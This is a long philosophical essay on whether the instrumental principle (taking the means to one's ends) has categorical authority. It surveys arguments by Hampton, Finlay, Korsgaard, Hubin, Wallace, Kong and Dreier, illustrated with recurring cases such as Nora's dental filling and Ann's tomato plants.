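Mackie's queer features would have to motivate people as well as give them reasons. Hampton made a parallel claim about instrumental norms. As Mintoff summarises it, their motivational force needs the same nonnatural explanation as that of moral norms. This claim is separate from her claim about authority, because people could have a real reason to take the means to their ends even if desire alone motivated them to do so.

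Thomas Nagel had argued along similar lines in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), using the example of a vending machine. Finlay examines the passage closely in *Motivation to the Means*. Nagel has no difficulty with the idea that thirst can move someone to drink, but he finds it more puzzling that thirst can move her to put a coin in a slot. She also needs beliefs about money and vending machines, but listing them does not explain how they combine with her thirst to produce the action.

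Finlay considers three simple explanations that a Humean might give. Human minds may just happen to work so that a desire and a belief about means produce motivation. The desire and the belief may instead produce a new desire, to insert the coin. Or people may have a standing desire to take the means to whatever they want, which natural selection would favour. Rationalists object that these are all facts about how human minds happen to work, and that minds could have worked differently. Korsgaard imagines a creature that can work out the means to its ends but is not moved to take them. Nagel imagines someone whose thirst makes him want to put a coin in a pencil sharpener. Thirst causes his behaviour as well as that of the woman at the vending machine, but we can make sense only of hers. Nagel thinks the difference is that she is responding to a reason.

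Donald Davidson suggested that the reason for an action is a desire paired with a belief. If so, a Humean could agree that the woman acts for a reason. Finlay, who sides with the Humeans, thinks this reply fails because the reason why someone acted is not the same as a reason why she should. Metal fatigue can be the reason why a plane crashed without being a reason in favour of crashing. Finlay concedes that people are sometimes moved by reasons that count in favour of acting, and that a Humean must allow for this.

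His own solution depends on what it is to desire something. Nagel and Korsgaard seem to agree that desiring an end involves having some motivation towards it. It is tempting to take this as motivation to *do* the thing desired, as the desire to drink is motivation to drink. But a father can want his children to be happy, and their being happy is not something he can do. Finlay concludes that the motivation must be towards *making the end so*, and the rest follows quickly:

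- To desire an end is to have motivation towards making it so.
- To believe that an action is a means to an end is to believe that it is a way, or part of a way, of making the end so.
- So whoever desires an end has motivation towards what she believes to be means to it.

On this account, motivation towards the end already was motivation towards the means, so it doesn't have to be transferred from one to the other. Inserting a coin seems remote from thirst only because of how we have described it. The woman would probably say that she was getting a drink. Her desire does need the help of a belief, but that isn't suspicious, since even drinking requires the belief that there is liquid in one's mouth.

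If Finlay is right, Korsgaard's creature is impossible, since something with no motivation towards the means would not desire the end. But he requires only a little motivation. In one of his examples, Jason is secretly in love with his brother's wife and never acts on it, but when he considers a job abroad, he briefly counts the separation from her against the job. For Finlay, this sort of mental activity is enough for desire.

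This answers Nagel's puzzle about desire if Finlay is right about what desire is. He admits that his explanation fails if desire is instead a feeling or a judgement that something is good, and his case against these rival theories is brief and relies mostly on intuition. Mintoff assumes less. People who accept the premises of an argument usually come to believe its conclusion, and he thinks that a naturalistic explanation of this can be matched by one for means and ends. Such an explanation may describe only how human minds happen to work, but it would still be naturalistic. We can also imagine a creature that draws no conclusions from its beliefs, and this does not show that human inference depends on anything nonnatural.

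Even a complete explanation of motivation would leave Hampton's claim about authority standing, because Finlay's theory is about desire and the instrumental principle is about what people intend. The man on the windowsill of the burning hotel intends to live. He may even have some motivation towards jumping, as Jason has some motivation towards his brother's wife, and he still does not jump. Finlay's theory of desire does not say what is wrong with him. (In *Against All Reason?* Finlay denies that he violates any general norm.)

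### Accepting both or doubting both

If Hampton is right about authority, she has shown that if science's failure to recognise objective authority counts against moral norms, it counts against instrumental norms too. Someone who is sure that Nora is making a mistake can infer that the objection from science must be wrong, but someone who is sure of the objection can infer instead that Nora violates nothing with real authority over her. Hampton needs a reason to prefer the first inference.

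Some Humeans would be reluctant to draw the second conclusion. Finlay cites Joyce and Michael Smith among those who think that desire produces all motivation but still regard failing to be motivated to take the means to one's ends as culpable irrationality. Joyce is also an error theorist about morality, so he is the kind of opponent Hampton had in mind.

Hampton read Hume as a sceptic about practical reason in general, who denied that reason could guide action even by recommending means. If this reading is correct, Hume may have been more consistent than Humeans who accept instrumental requirements but reject categorical ones, since he doubted both. Kong (2013), in *Hume and practical reason*, lists Hampton with Korsgaard and Elijah Millgram as proponents of this reading and argues against it, partly on the ground that it would leave Hume unable to justify his account of political justice.

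The American philosopher Allan Gibbard offers a modern account of norms in terms of human psychology and social life. On the kind of account Hampton associates with him, cultures create norms, and a norm's authority is simply its hold on people. In her sixth chapter, *Instrumental Reasoning and the Methodology of Science* (1998), Hampton concedes that this is the only account congenial to naturalism, but objects that it clashes with our intuitions and implies that our judgements about practical reason are in error. A naturalist who already accepts an error theory about morality, however, may not mind accepting one about practical reason too.

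Hampton therefore gives a further argument, about science itself. Naturalists think that we ought to believe scientists and not astrologers or mystics. They mean that scientific methods deserve to guide belief whatever anyone's culture has taught, not merely that our culture happens to treat scientists as authorities. According to Hampton's chapter, this is the same objective authority that naturalists say does not exist. Anyone who rejects such authority on scientific grounds has to rely on it, so the rejection is self-refuting.

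Hampton's argument is ingenious, but it does not quite work. It is legitimate to assume something in order to refute it, as any proof by contradiction does. If trusting the methods of science led to the conclusion that no methods have objective authority, that would be at least as much a problem for objective authority as for the sceptic. The naturalist can also explain her preference for scientists without using the word "ought". Astronomers predict eclipses accurately, and astrologers have no comparable record. Hampton would ask why a good record gives anyone a reason to believe astronomers. The naturalist can reply, as some error theorists reply to Cuneo, that the evidence supports what astronomers say whether or not it gives anybody a reason to believe it.

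Even if the argument succeeded, it would establish the authority of norms of belief, and Hampton would still have to show that norms of action have authority too. By this stage her argument no longer depends much on the instrumental principle. She needs reasons for belief to show that objective authority exists at all, so her case for accepting both kinds of practical norm is only as good as the argument from those reasons.

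Doubting both also means giving up less than it first appears. A Humean who doubts the authority of instrumental norms can still reason about means. Nora can still want to keep her tooth and know that she needs a filling, and if Finlay is right, her desire already gives her some motivation to see the dentist. But the Humean can no longer say that Nora has a reason to respect the standard she fails to meet. This is a serious loss for anyone who wants a theory of what people ought to do, though not for someone who only wants to explain their behavior.

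## Korsgaard on why the instrumental principle cannot stand alone

Hampton's argument rests on a comparison between instrumental norms and norms about ends, so a Humean can answer it by finding a relevant difference between them. That answer would not work against Korsgaard's claim, in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), that instrumental norms depend on norms about ends. In the abstract, she calls the view that reason requires only taking the means to our ends "incoherent".

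Korsgaard has a short argument for this and a longer one. The short one concerns two versions of the principle, which *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, a defence of Kant against Korsgaard, quotes from her paper. On the first, if you have a reason to pursue an end, you have a reason to take the means. On the second, if you are *going to* pursue an end, you have a reason to take the means. The second version seems to derive a reason from the mere fact that someone is going to do something. The first avoids this problem, but it gives you a reason to act only if you already have a reason to pursue some end. Similarly, a law of inheritance determines who gets a dead man's house, but if people could get houses only by inheriting them, nobody would ever have owned one. So anyone who combines the first version with the closure clause, the claim that practical reason requires nothing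 else, has to conclude that there are no reasons for action at all.

This argument applies to principles about reasons, but many Humeans accept only a principle about coherence, which doesn't transmit reasons from ends to means and so doesn't require that there be reasons for ends. Korsgaard's longer argument also applies to coherence principles, because it starts from what any principle must be like for people to use it.

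### A principle that nobody can break

Hubin introduces the longer argument with a king from *The Little Prince* who says that even the stars obey him. When the prince asks for a sunset, the king consults an almanac and promises to command one at about twenty to eight that evening. Nothing ever disobeys him, but he governs nothing, because he commands only what would happen anyway. Korsgaard thinks a principle of reason would be equally idle if people could not violate it, since nobody could use it to decide what to do.

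She argues that Hume's view has this result. As she reads him, a person's end is whatever he wants most, and his actions show what that is. Nora says she intends to keep her tooth but will not book the filling. By this standard, she most wanted to avoid the dentist, and she took effective means to that end. If she had gone, that would have shown that she wanted the filling most. Korsgaard complains that whatever people do "counts as following" the principle.

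Some economists have held a similar view, called revealed preference, that to prefer one thing to another is to choose it or be disposed to choose it. Amartya Sen observed that on such definitions you "can hardly escape maximizing your own utility, except through inconsistency". Hubin argues that people could not even be inconsistent. The standard example of inconsistency is a woman who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She will pay a dollar for each swap and end up with what she started with, three dollars poorer. But Arnold, at a spa, pays a dollar to move from the jacuzzi to the sauna, another to move to the pool, and a third to return to the jacuzzi. Nobody thinks Arnold is irrational. His choices follow the same pattern as the woman's, so if preference is nothing more than choice, she is not irrational either.

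A Humean therefore has to distinguish people's ends from what they do. Korsgaard sees two ways to do this, and she thinks that each brings in a further norm:

- The Humean can say that a person's ends are what he has *reason* to want. This assumes that there are reasons to want some things and not others, which Humeans were supposed to deny.
- The Humean can say that a person's ends are what he *really* wants, as opposed to what tempts him at the moment. But then reason must require him to pursue what he really wants when he is about to pursue something else, and that requirement is not about means.

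Either nobody can violate the Humean's principle or, however she draws the distinction, the Humean accepts a categorical requirement of her own.

Hubin doubts that Hume held the view Korsgaard attributes to him. Hume wrote of people who choose "means insufficient for the design'd end", which would be impossible if people's ends were whatever their conduct achieved. But modern Humeans can face the dilemma regardless of what Hume thought, so Hubin grants the point and answers for them.

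### Amelia and her mother

Hubin agrees that a norm must be able to correct people, but he thinks Korsgaard slightly misstates the requirement. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, volunteers wrongly believed they were giving another person electric shocks. A volunteer who refused to go on because he thought it wrong to harm innocent people was acting on a norm he could not have violated there, since nothing he did would have harmed anyone. Hubin thinks the king's commands are defective because the king fits them to what he expects to happen anyway. He thinks Korsgaard could accept this correction, and little in the dilemma depends on it.

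His main reply is that people's ends, pursuits and conduct can all fail to match one another even if there is no norm about ends. He imagines Amelia, who has an overbearing mother and keeps making remarks that start quarrels. She makes the remarks on purpose, but she is not trying to start a quarrel and would much prefer to avoid one. A Humean can tell her that she has a reason to keep quiet. The advice is to change what she does, and it is based only on what she wants.

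Suppose that Amelia does learn to hold her tongue. She wants a healthy relationship with her mother most of all, and she pursues harmony because she thinks it will lead to one. She is wrong, because her mother will stop interfering only if Amelia stands up to her. Hubin calls anything a person sets out to bring about a pursuit, and the things she values for their own sake her ends. Amelia's pursuit of harmony does not serve her end, so a Humean can criticise the pursuit as well and advise her to have the argument.

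Humeans can even criticise ends, up to a point. Suppose Amelia values having a healthy relationship with her mother, but this would take so much effort that she could achieve nothing else, and she can't stop working at it as long as she values it. Then her other ends give her a reason to try to stop valuing it. Humeans cannot call the end irrational in itself, but Hubin thinks critics who demand this are only restating their disagreement with Humeans.

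The Amelia who pursues harmony does not violate the instrumental principle. She takes the means she believes necessary, and her mistake is about her mother, as Hubin more or less concedes in a note. She would violate the principle in a slightly different story, where she intends to get through lunch without a quarrel and believes that, to do so, she must decide not to mention her brother's divorce. She refuses to rule out mentioning it, but she does not give up on a peaceful lunch. We can describe this failure by saying what she intends, believes and refuses to do, without saying that peaceful lunches are worth having or that peace is what she really wants. Korsgaard's two ways of separating ends from conduct are therefore not the only ones.

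Hubin also has an answer for Humeans who do talk about what people really want. He says that "Pursue what you really want" only restates the Humean theory, quoting David Lewis: "what is already there cannot be added". Korsgaard could reply that it is still a norm, and still not one about means. Hubin accepts this, since Humeans also hold that reasons originate in what the agent values. But a Humean who had never distinguished ends from conduct would need that claim just as much, so the need for it doesn't depend on whether people can violate the principle. Hubin concludes that Korsgaard's real worry is where reasons for ends come from, which was the subject of her short argument.

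Warren Quinn, another critic of Humeans, had the same worry. He imagined a person disposed to turn on any radio she sees that is off. The disposition gives her no reason to turn on radios, and Quinn asked why desires should do any better if they too are states that dispose people to act. Hubin replies that valuing something involves more than a disposition, since people can be disposed to fall asleep at department meetings without valuing it. But he suspects that adding feelings of pleasure or regret to the disposition would not have satisfied Quinn, because one could still ask why any of these states should give a person a reason.

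Hubin's solution is to deny that there must be reasons for ends. He thinks an action's rational advisability consists in its being suitably related to what the agent values, as some philosophers of law think a statute's validity consists in its relation to a basic rule that is itself neither valid nor invalid. This gives reasons a starting point without a norm about ends, but it also makes their authority rather modest. Hubin remarks that he would urge people with Nazi values to act against their reasons, in this sense of "reason". His solution therefore gives Humeans an answer to Korsgaard if they can accept reasons with this limited authority, but it is little help to those who want instrumental reasons to have the authority that Hampton found in them.

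### Giving oneself a law

Korsgaard is also dissatisfied with the usual rationalist account of the instrumental principle. A rationalist may argue that anyone who wills an end wills the means insofar as he is rational, so if I will an end, I ought to will the means. She points out that the premise already assumes that reason requires people to take the means. If the man on the windowsill of the burning hotel asks why this requirement binds *him*, telling him that a perfectly rational person would jump does not do much to answer his question.

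Her own answer appeals to the intention to live that he himself formed. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she writes that to will an end "is to give oneself a law". Someone who decides to learn Italian makes herself responsible for learning it, and so prescribes to herself whatever steps that takes. If she then refuses to open the grammar book, she breaks her own law. On this account, willing an end constitutively involves making this commitment but not keeping it, so people can will an end and still fail to take the steps it requires.

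Korsgaard sometimes states her view too strongly. *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives* (Kong 2012) quotes her as saying that if you do not follow the instrumental principle, "you are not willing the end at all". Read literally, this would make the principle impossible to violate, because anyone who refused the means would have stopped willing the end. Her own objection to Hume would then apply to her. She needs the weaker claim that willing an end involves a commitment people can break.

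Korsgaard also argues from the case of people who never follow through. Suppose that idleness keeps the student of Italian from her first lesson, timidity from her second and depression from the rest, and that the same happens with everything else she takes up. Her desire to learn merely alternates with the desires that distract her. Korsgaard thinks that such a person has no will distinct from her passing impulses. Writing in the first person, she says that "my will is never active" and that I, "considered as an agent, do not exist". So to have a will, a person must at least sometimes take the means to her ends despite temptation.

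Korsgaard introduces norms about ends when she considers what it takes to stay committed to an end. When the lessons get dull and her friends invite her out, the student needs "something to say to myself" about why she is carrying on, and having wanted to learn Italian yesterday is not enough. Korsgaard concludes that the student must regard learning it as good, or at least as something she has a reason to do. Korsgaard also discusses a "heroic existentialist", who chooses an end without thinking that anything recommends it. She is not sure anyone could do this, but she thinks that someone who did would have to believe that his choice had *created* a reason, and so even he would accept a norm about ends, that people have reason to pursue what they have chosen.

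### Spite, rum and the occasional lapse

Wallace doubts that people have to endorse their ends in this way. He describes a case of akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement, in which a man decides to go out and buy a bottle of rum despite thinking he shouldn't. The man finds the first shop closed and the second sold out, and keeps looking. Suppose he believes that he now has to drive to the only shop still selling rum. If he refuses to go but still intends to get the rum, he violates the instrumental principle as clearly as someone pursuing an end he thinks good. The principle therefore applies to him even though he thinks buying the rum is a bad idea.

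Korsgaard would want to know what the man who wants rum says to himself between shops. Wallace answers that he can say he has resolved to buy some. This does not justify the trip, but people can carry out intentions that they can't justify. Wallace concedes that such intentions are a poor basis for planning. A man who thinks he ought to spend next Saturday at the office can hardly make plans around an intention to stay at home and watch the game, since he will be hoping not to act on it. So Korsgaard may be right about the student of Italian, who has to keep going for years, but wrong about the man who wants rum tonight.

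Korsgaard also argues that choices need a universal principle behind them, because otherwise a person's choosing something would be no different from her desires pushing her into it. Here Korsgaard again relies on the possibility of failure, since a choice must be something one can fail to carry out. Wallace thinks a plan is enough to make failure possible. He imagines resolving, out of spite, to burn all his roommate's books. If he overlooks the cookbooks in the kitchen, he has failed to do what he set out to do, although he never believed that burning books was good in any way.

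This disagreement rests on a comparison between willing and believing, both of which Korsgaard regards as essentially normative. Wallace thinks the two differ. It is paradoxical to say "It's true that it is raining, but I don't believe it", because believing something involves accepting it as true, but it is not paradoxical to say "I ought to stay in, but I'm going out".

Wallace keeps Korsgaard's idea that intending an end involves a commitment to realising it, but drops her claim that the commitment involves endorsement. He must then explain why the commitment should require anything of people who think their ends are bad. He answers that nobody can intend to do something without believing it is possible. So the man who intends to get rum believes he can get some. He also believes he can't get any unless he intends to drive across town, and he knows he does not intend to. These beliefs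 conflict, so he is violating an ordinary requirement on belief.

This explanation has a gap. If the man wrongly believed that he did intend to drive, his beliefs would be consistent, but he would still be violating the instrumental principle. Wallace replies that such mistakes are irrational, because people can normally tell what they intend. Michael Bratman, among others, thinks that people can be wrong about their own intentions without being irrational. If Wallace is right, however, the instrumental principle needs support only from norms of belief, and Korsgaard's claim that it needs norms about ends is false.

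Niko Kolodny and Shaver (2006), in *Korsgaard on Hypothetical Imperatives*, object to the argument about the person who never follows through. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their point is that this argument gives people a reason to take the means only when a failure belongs to a pattern serious enough to threaten their agency. Someone who has carried out her plans for forty years can neglect one filling without losing her will, but she is just as incoherent as Nora. The man on the windowsill may likewise have been decisive all his life, and his lapse ends his agency only because he dies in the fire. To explain what is wrong with a single lapse, Korsgaard has to rely on her claim that willing an end is giving oneself a law, which Wallace disputes.

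Shaver has a more general complaint. Korsgaard faults other rationalists for not explaining why a person should care about taking the means to her ends, and she offers self-legislation as the explanation. Shaver argues that this question is not a serious worry, and that Kant's argument is neither better than the ones other rationalists give nor very different from them. If he is right, a rationalist can simply hold that reason requires people to take the means. (David Enoch has turned a similar question on Korsgaard by asking why anyone should care about being an agent.)

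### Whether Kant agreed

Korsgaard attributes her account to Kant, though she thinks he had not yet reached it in the *Groundwork*. Kong argues that it is not Kant's view, because Kant kept instrumental and moral reason apart. Like Schroeder, Kong appeals to Kant's analysis of willing an end, but the most striking evidence is a footnote in Kant's *Religion*. Kant writes that someone might reason very well about what he wants and how to get it "without thereby even suspecting the possibility" of a moral law. Kong thinks this directly contradicts Korsgaard. The footnote is awkward for her, but people can rely on a principle without suspecting that it exists, as most speakers of a language rely on its grammar.

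Kong's own interpretation is that instrumental norms come from standards of practical efficiency and from good theoretical reasoning about causes and effects. This explains what is wrong with someone who chooses useless means because he has not bothered to find out how the world works. It does less to explain what is wrong with the man on the windowsill, who knows exactly what would save him.

The defence of Kant in *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* does better with that kind of case. Suppose that a man is determined to lose twenty pounds and concludes that the only way is to give up chocolate. He can't consistently be determined to lose the weight and unwilling to do the one thing that would achieve it. So, from his own point of view, it is necessary to give up chocolate. Since he badly wants some anyway, this necessity confronts him as a demand, an "ought" that disappears if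 he decides to stay as he is. He need not have any good reason to lose weight. People can prefer an end at the moment of decision while knowing that they ought not to pursue it, and the demand arises all the same. (Steigleder, in *Hypothetische Imperative als reflexive Urteile*, likewise defends Kant's claim that hypothetical imperatives are analytic.)

This is a plausible account of what Kant thought, and it is simpler than Korsgaard's. But it is an incomplete reply to her, because the whole sequence depends on a requirement that the man be consistent. Korsgaard objected that the rationalists assumed this sort of requirement without saying why it binds anyone.

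Korsgaard (2024) corrects Kant more openly in *How We Can Be Free*, her latest statement of the view. She argues that he was wrong to think that hypothetical imperatives, unlike the categorical imperative, needed no special foundation. Like Hill, she separates particular hypothetical imperatives from the general principle behind them, but unlike him, she denies that this principle is itself hypothetical, because it applies to "all rational beings, without condition". She thus explicitly defends P2, the step that classes such a principle as categorical. She regards this principle and the categorical imperative as parts of "the logic of practical reason", which people use to work out what to do in particular situations, and she holds that conforming to both is constitutive of action.

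Korsgaard derives the categorical imperative from freedom. When people decide what to do, they have to think of themselves as free, in the sense that nothing outside their own will settles the matter for them. But the will is a kind of cause, and she follows Kant in holding that a cause must operate according to some law. If the will is free, this law cannot come from outside it. That excludes any law that binds people only because of something else, such as God's command. According to Kant, the only law left is the categorical imperative, which requires people to act on principles that are laws by virtue of their universal form.

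The instrumental principle plays no part in these steps. The argument traces both principles to a common source in the nature of action, but two principles can share a source without either depending on the other. The relation is therefore weaker than the one Korsgaard claimed in 1997, when she held that there could be no requirement to take the means unless some ends were required.

### From some norm about ends to a moral one

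Even if the instrumental principle needs a norm about ends, that norm might not be a moral one. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* quotes Korsgaard's statement of her conclusion, which becomes weaker as it goes on. She first says that there can be no hypothetical imperatives without categorical ones, then that there must at least be "principles which direct us to the pursuit of certain ends", and finally that there must be "something which gives normative status to our ends".

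Almost anyone can accept the last of these claims. The heroic existentialist thinks that his choices give his ends their status, and a Humean can say that valuing something is enough to make it an end. Principles that direct people to particular ends are harder for a Humean to accept, but they could still be principles of self-interest. "Pursue your own happiness over your whole life" directs people to an end, and an egoist could agree with everything in the nested dilemma without accepting any principle beyond that one. The dilemma supports only the weakest claim, because it requires only that the Humean have some basis for counting some of a person's wants as her ends and discounting others.

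Korsgaard has other arguments meant to lead to morality. One of them, which *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard’s approach to ethics* calls the regress argument, connects autonomy with Kant's Formula of Humanity, the rule that one must always treat humanity, in oneself and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. Roughly, people regard the things they choose as good, although they can find nothing in those things that makes them good unconditionally. They must therefore suppose that rational choice makes its objects good, and so they must value the capacity for rational choice. Even if the student of Italian accepts all this about herself, she still has to get from valuing her own capacity to choose to valuing everyone else's. She can admit that other people's choices give them reasons, just as hers do for her, without thinking that their choices give her any.

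Korsgaard's other main argument for morality relies on the idea that reasons are universal. Wallace agrees that reasons are general in a modest way. If being in the mood for an action film is a reason to see one tonight, then, other things being equal, it would be a reason on another night too. But even very unpleasant people can accept this. Kong borrows G. A. Cohen's example of a Mafioso who has made it his end to kill someone. As Kong presents Korsgaard's view, the Mafioso would have to will his principle as a universal law, and would then have to give up the killing. Yet he may willingly accept that anyone in his position should do the same, and that his rivals have an equally good reason to try to kill him.

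Kant's test is stricter than this, because a principle passes only if it could be a law for all rational beings, and perhaps the Mafioso's principle would fail. But the test comes from the argument about freedom, not from the requirement to take the means to one's ends, which the Mafioso satisfies when he loads his gun.

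## Dreier on the special status of the instrumental principle

A Humean can accept P1, P2 and P3, and agree with Hampton that the instrumental principle has authority over everyone, whatever they want. He can admit that reason makes this one categorical requirement and still argue that it is special in a way that moral requirements are not. James Dreier gives the best-known argument of this kind in two papers, from 1997 and 2001. The later one, *Humean Doubts about Categorical Imperatives*, is a chapter of Millgram's collection *Varieties of Practical Reasoning*.

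Dreier calls his version of the principle the means/ends rule. According to *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational* (Jollimore 2005), the rule is that if you desire to do one thing, and believe that you will do it by doing another, you ought to do the other. This is looser than the instrumental principle. It covers desires as well as intentions, it covers any means that would work and not only those the agent believes necessary, and it doesn't mention the option of giving up the end. Read strictly, it implies that someone who would like a BMW, and believes she could get one by stealing it, ought to steal it, so the rule is easier to believe if "ought" means only "has some reason to". These differences matter less than they seem to, because Dreier's argument is about what would happen to a person who never took the means to anything.

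### Ann and the missing desire

Dreier gives the example of Ann, who is not moved to take the means to her ends. For instance, she might want her tomato plants to survive tonight's frost and believe that she can save them by covering them with a sheet, but have no inclination to fetch one. Most people would fetch a sheet once told that it would save the plants, but Ann already knows this and it makes no difference to her.

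Suppose we gave Ann a further desire, to follow the means/ends rule, and she believed that covering the plants with the sheet would satisfy it. To act on this desire, she would still have to take the means to something she wants, which she does not do. She would then have two desires that she does nothing about instead of one. A third desire, to act on the second, would not help either.

Dreier calls this the Tortoise argument, after a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept that two sides of a triangle are equal to each other. The Tortoise grants that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that the two sides are equal to the same thing, but he does not draw the conclusion. Achilles adds another premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants that too and still does not draw the conclusion.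 Achilles could go on adding premises forever, because the Tortoise does not apply *modus ponens* to the premises he accepts and would not apply it to a new one either. A further premise does not help the Tortoise, just as a further desire does not help Ann.

Ann does not need to be able to state the means/ends rule. As Jollimore notes, she only needs to be motivated in the way it requires. (If Finlay is right that desiring an end already involves some motivation towards the means, nobody could be quite like Ann. That would not hurt Dreier much, since he uses her to show how much a person would lose by lacking the rule.)

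Unlike Ann, Carl takes the means to his ends, but he is unmoved by the rule that people should keep their promises. If he asks why he should keep one, we may be able to point to something he cares about, for example that his friends will stop lending him money if he breaks it. Or we might get him to want to be a man of his word. Either would work, because Carl acts on his desires. So a person who doesn't accept a moral rule can still be open to reasons, including reasons to follow that rule, whereas Ann isn't open to reasons for anything.

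Dreier concludes that accepting the means/ends rule is a condition of being open to reasons at all. Accepting moral rules is not, so Carl can fairly ask for a further reason to follow them. The means/ends rule is the only rule for which he cannot fairly ask this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dreier takes this to support the view that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons".

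Hampton had used much the same regress to argue that instrumental norms don't get their authority from a desire to be rational, and Dreier agrees. But Hampton went on to say that moral norms could have the same authority. Dreier thinks the regress explains why the instrumental principle doesn't need support from desire, and that this explanation doesn't extend to morality.

A Humean who accepts the means/ends rule on these terms also concedes little. Cullity and Gaut (1997), in their introduction to *Ethics and Practical Reason*, the volume that contains Dreier's earlier paper, think that any sensible theory must treat the instrumental norm as categorically binding. They add that the reasons it supplies can still depend on what the agent wants. The rule applies to Ann whatever her ends are, but it gives her a reason to fetch a sheet only because she wants the tomatoes to live. A moral requirement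 would be categorical in this way and would also supply reasons that did not depend on her ends, which are the kind Humeans have always found hardest to accept.

### Asking why one should take the means

Peter Railton's *On the Hypothetical and Non-Hypothetical in Reasoning about Belief and Action* (1997), in the same volume, makes a related argument that begins with belief. Philosophers usually assume that two people with the same evidence and background beliefs have the same reasons to believe something, even if their goals are quite different. Railton looks for a basis for this in what it is to believe something, and then looks for a similar basis for some reasons for action in what it is to act.

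Cullity and Gaut describe two accounts of agency that Railton considers. On the "High Brow" account, part of being an agent is aiming at what one judges to be good. On the "Low Brow" account, it is aiming at what one wants. A Humean would prefer the Low Brow account, but even this account makes trouble for a sceptic who asks why she should follow the instrumental rule. Railton takes her to be asking whether following it would advance her ends. Only someone already committed to taking the means to her ends would be interested in the answer, so by asking she reveals the commitment she is questioning.

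The sceptic might reply that this commitment is just one of her ends, which she could give up as she might give up golf. Railton uses the regress to answer that an end of following the rule would have no effect on her unless she already took the means to her ends, so the commitment "cannot be just another end of yours".

According to Cullity and Gaut, Dreier thinks the justification of the instrumental principle still depends on whether people would continue to endorse it in reflective equilibrium, the state they reach by adjusting their principles and particular judgements until the two fit together. The result depends partly on their starting points, some of which are hypothetical.

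Wedgwood (2005), in *Railton on Normativity*, raises a question that neither the regress nor the charge of self-defeat seems to answer. The sceptic can regard instrumental rationality as a capacity that she exercises on whatever ends she has, rather than as an end itself. The regress then doesn't threaten her, because unlike Ann she regularly takes the means to her ends. But she can still ask for a philosophical explanation of why she *should* exercise this capacity. People ask this about other capacities too. Someone who is good at holding grudges may wonder whether she ought to hold them, and it would not answer her question to say that she has this capacity, or even that she can't help using it.

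Wedgwood's question is awkward for Dreier too. Ann shows that nobody could be argued into following the means/ends rule, since arguing with someone about what to do relies on her following it already. This explains why it is pointless to offer her a further reason. It does not explain why the rule has authority over her, or over the rest of us. (Sharon Street has a more direct answer, that taking the means is part of what it is to value something in the first place.)

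If the question has no good answer, Dreier can no longer treat the instrumental principle as a special requirement, and the rationalist's argument against Humeans is weaker too. That argument needs P1 to be about real reasons, and a rule that people merely cannot help following would not provide any.

### A charge that the agent cannot shrug off

Before he replied to Korsgaard, Hubin had looked elsewhere for what is special. Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, does not use the regress. He starts from a long-standing attraction of Humean theories, which is that they seem to explain why reasons move people. If a person's reasons come from her desires, it is unsurprising that they tend to move her. But people sometimes fail to act even on their own desires, so a Humean can say only that people are moved by their reasons *insofar as they are rational*. Korsgaard had pointed out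 that defenders of any theory can say the same about whatever it counts as a reason.

Hubin's reply relies on his distinction between the claim that reasons pass from ends to means and the claim about where they originate. He argues that the first is uncontroversial by answering an apparent counterexample. Suppose that a man longs for the respect of his estranged brother, and a psychosurgeon offers, free of charge, to forcibly operate on the brother's brain until he feels it. The man seems to have a reason to get his brother's respect but no reason to accept the offer. Hubin answers that the man's end, fully described, is respect that he has earned, and surgery is not a means to that.

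Carl has a reply to his critic that Nora lacks. When a critic tells Carl that he has a reason to keep his promise regardless of what he wants, Carl says that he doesn't care about promises. Whatever is wrong with this reply, it is not that he has failed to take the means to his ends. When a Humean critic tells Nora that she has a reason to book the filling, she cannot reply that she doesn't care about the tooth, because her caring about it gave her the reason. If the thought of keeping the tooth moves her but the thought of booking doesn't, she is irrational by almost anyone's standards. If even the thought of keeping the tooth doesn't move her, she is a conceptual oddity, because valuing something is by its nature a state that typically moves people. Hubin therefore calls the Humean charge of irrationality "unshruggable".

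This also suggests why rationalists care so much about showing that immoral people are irrational. In Hubin's metaphor, they have already beaten the immoralist with the club of immorality, to no effect, and want a bigger club. But the charge of irrationality has more force only because it judges people from their own point of view. If rationalists redefine rationality to require concern for other people, the immoralist can dismiss it as easily as she dismissed morality.

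Hubin claims less for this than Dreier claims for his argument. He says that other theories have not shown a similar connection between reasons and motivation, and he suspects that they can't, but he does not try to prove it. He also admits that a person may understand the charge and remain unmoved by it. Jollimore notes that Hubin draws no sceptical conclusion about the charge's force from this admission. Perhaps it should have made Hubin a little more sceptical. "Unshruggable" can only mean that Nora has no good reply to the charge, since she may still do nothing about it.

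A rationalist can accept most of this. Criticism based on someone's own values is harder to dismiss than criticism based on anything else. But people often dismiss sound criticism, and Carl's indifference to promises shows that he has no reason to keep them only if reasons must come from what he cares about. Hubin's comparison makes this Humean claim about the origin of reasons more attractive but does not prove it.

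### From indispensable to the only one

Schmidt, a critic of the closure clause, uses an analogy to object to Dreier's argument. Every good soup needs salt, but it does not follow that salt is the only proper seasoning. Similarly, even if everyone who acts for reasons needs the means/ends rule, there may be other rules of practical reason.

This is slightly unfair to Dreier, who does not go straight from "indispensable" to "the only one". He also assumes that if people can do without a rule, they are entitled to ask for a further reason to follow it, just as a cook who never asks why soup needs salt may reasonably ask why it needs tarragon. But most of the argument then depends on this assumption, and it is not clear what would answer Carl when he asks why he should keep his promises. If the answer has to appeal to something Carl wants, Dreier has assumed that reasons come from desires, which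 is what he set out to support. If it does not, the rationalist can say that Carl has a reason to keep his promise because he made it. This may not move Carl, but the danger to the tomatoes does not move Ann either, and according to the means/ends rule she still ought to cover them.

Part of the trouble is that "giving someone a reason" can mean either pointing out something that counts in favour of an action or getting the person to respond to it. Nobody can get Ann to respond. If it follows that she *has* no reasons, the means/ends rule gives her no reason to fetch the sheet, and it has no authority over the person who violates it most thoroughly. If it does not follow, a person can have reasons that do not move her, and Carl may have moral ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects similarly that even if nobody could have practical reasons without a disposition to take the means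 to one's ends, nothing follows about what anyone has reason to do.

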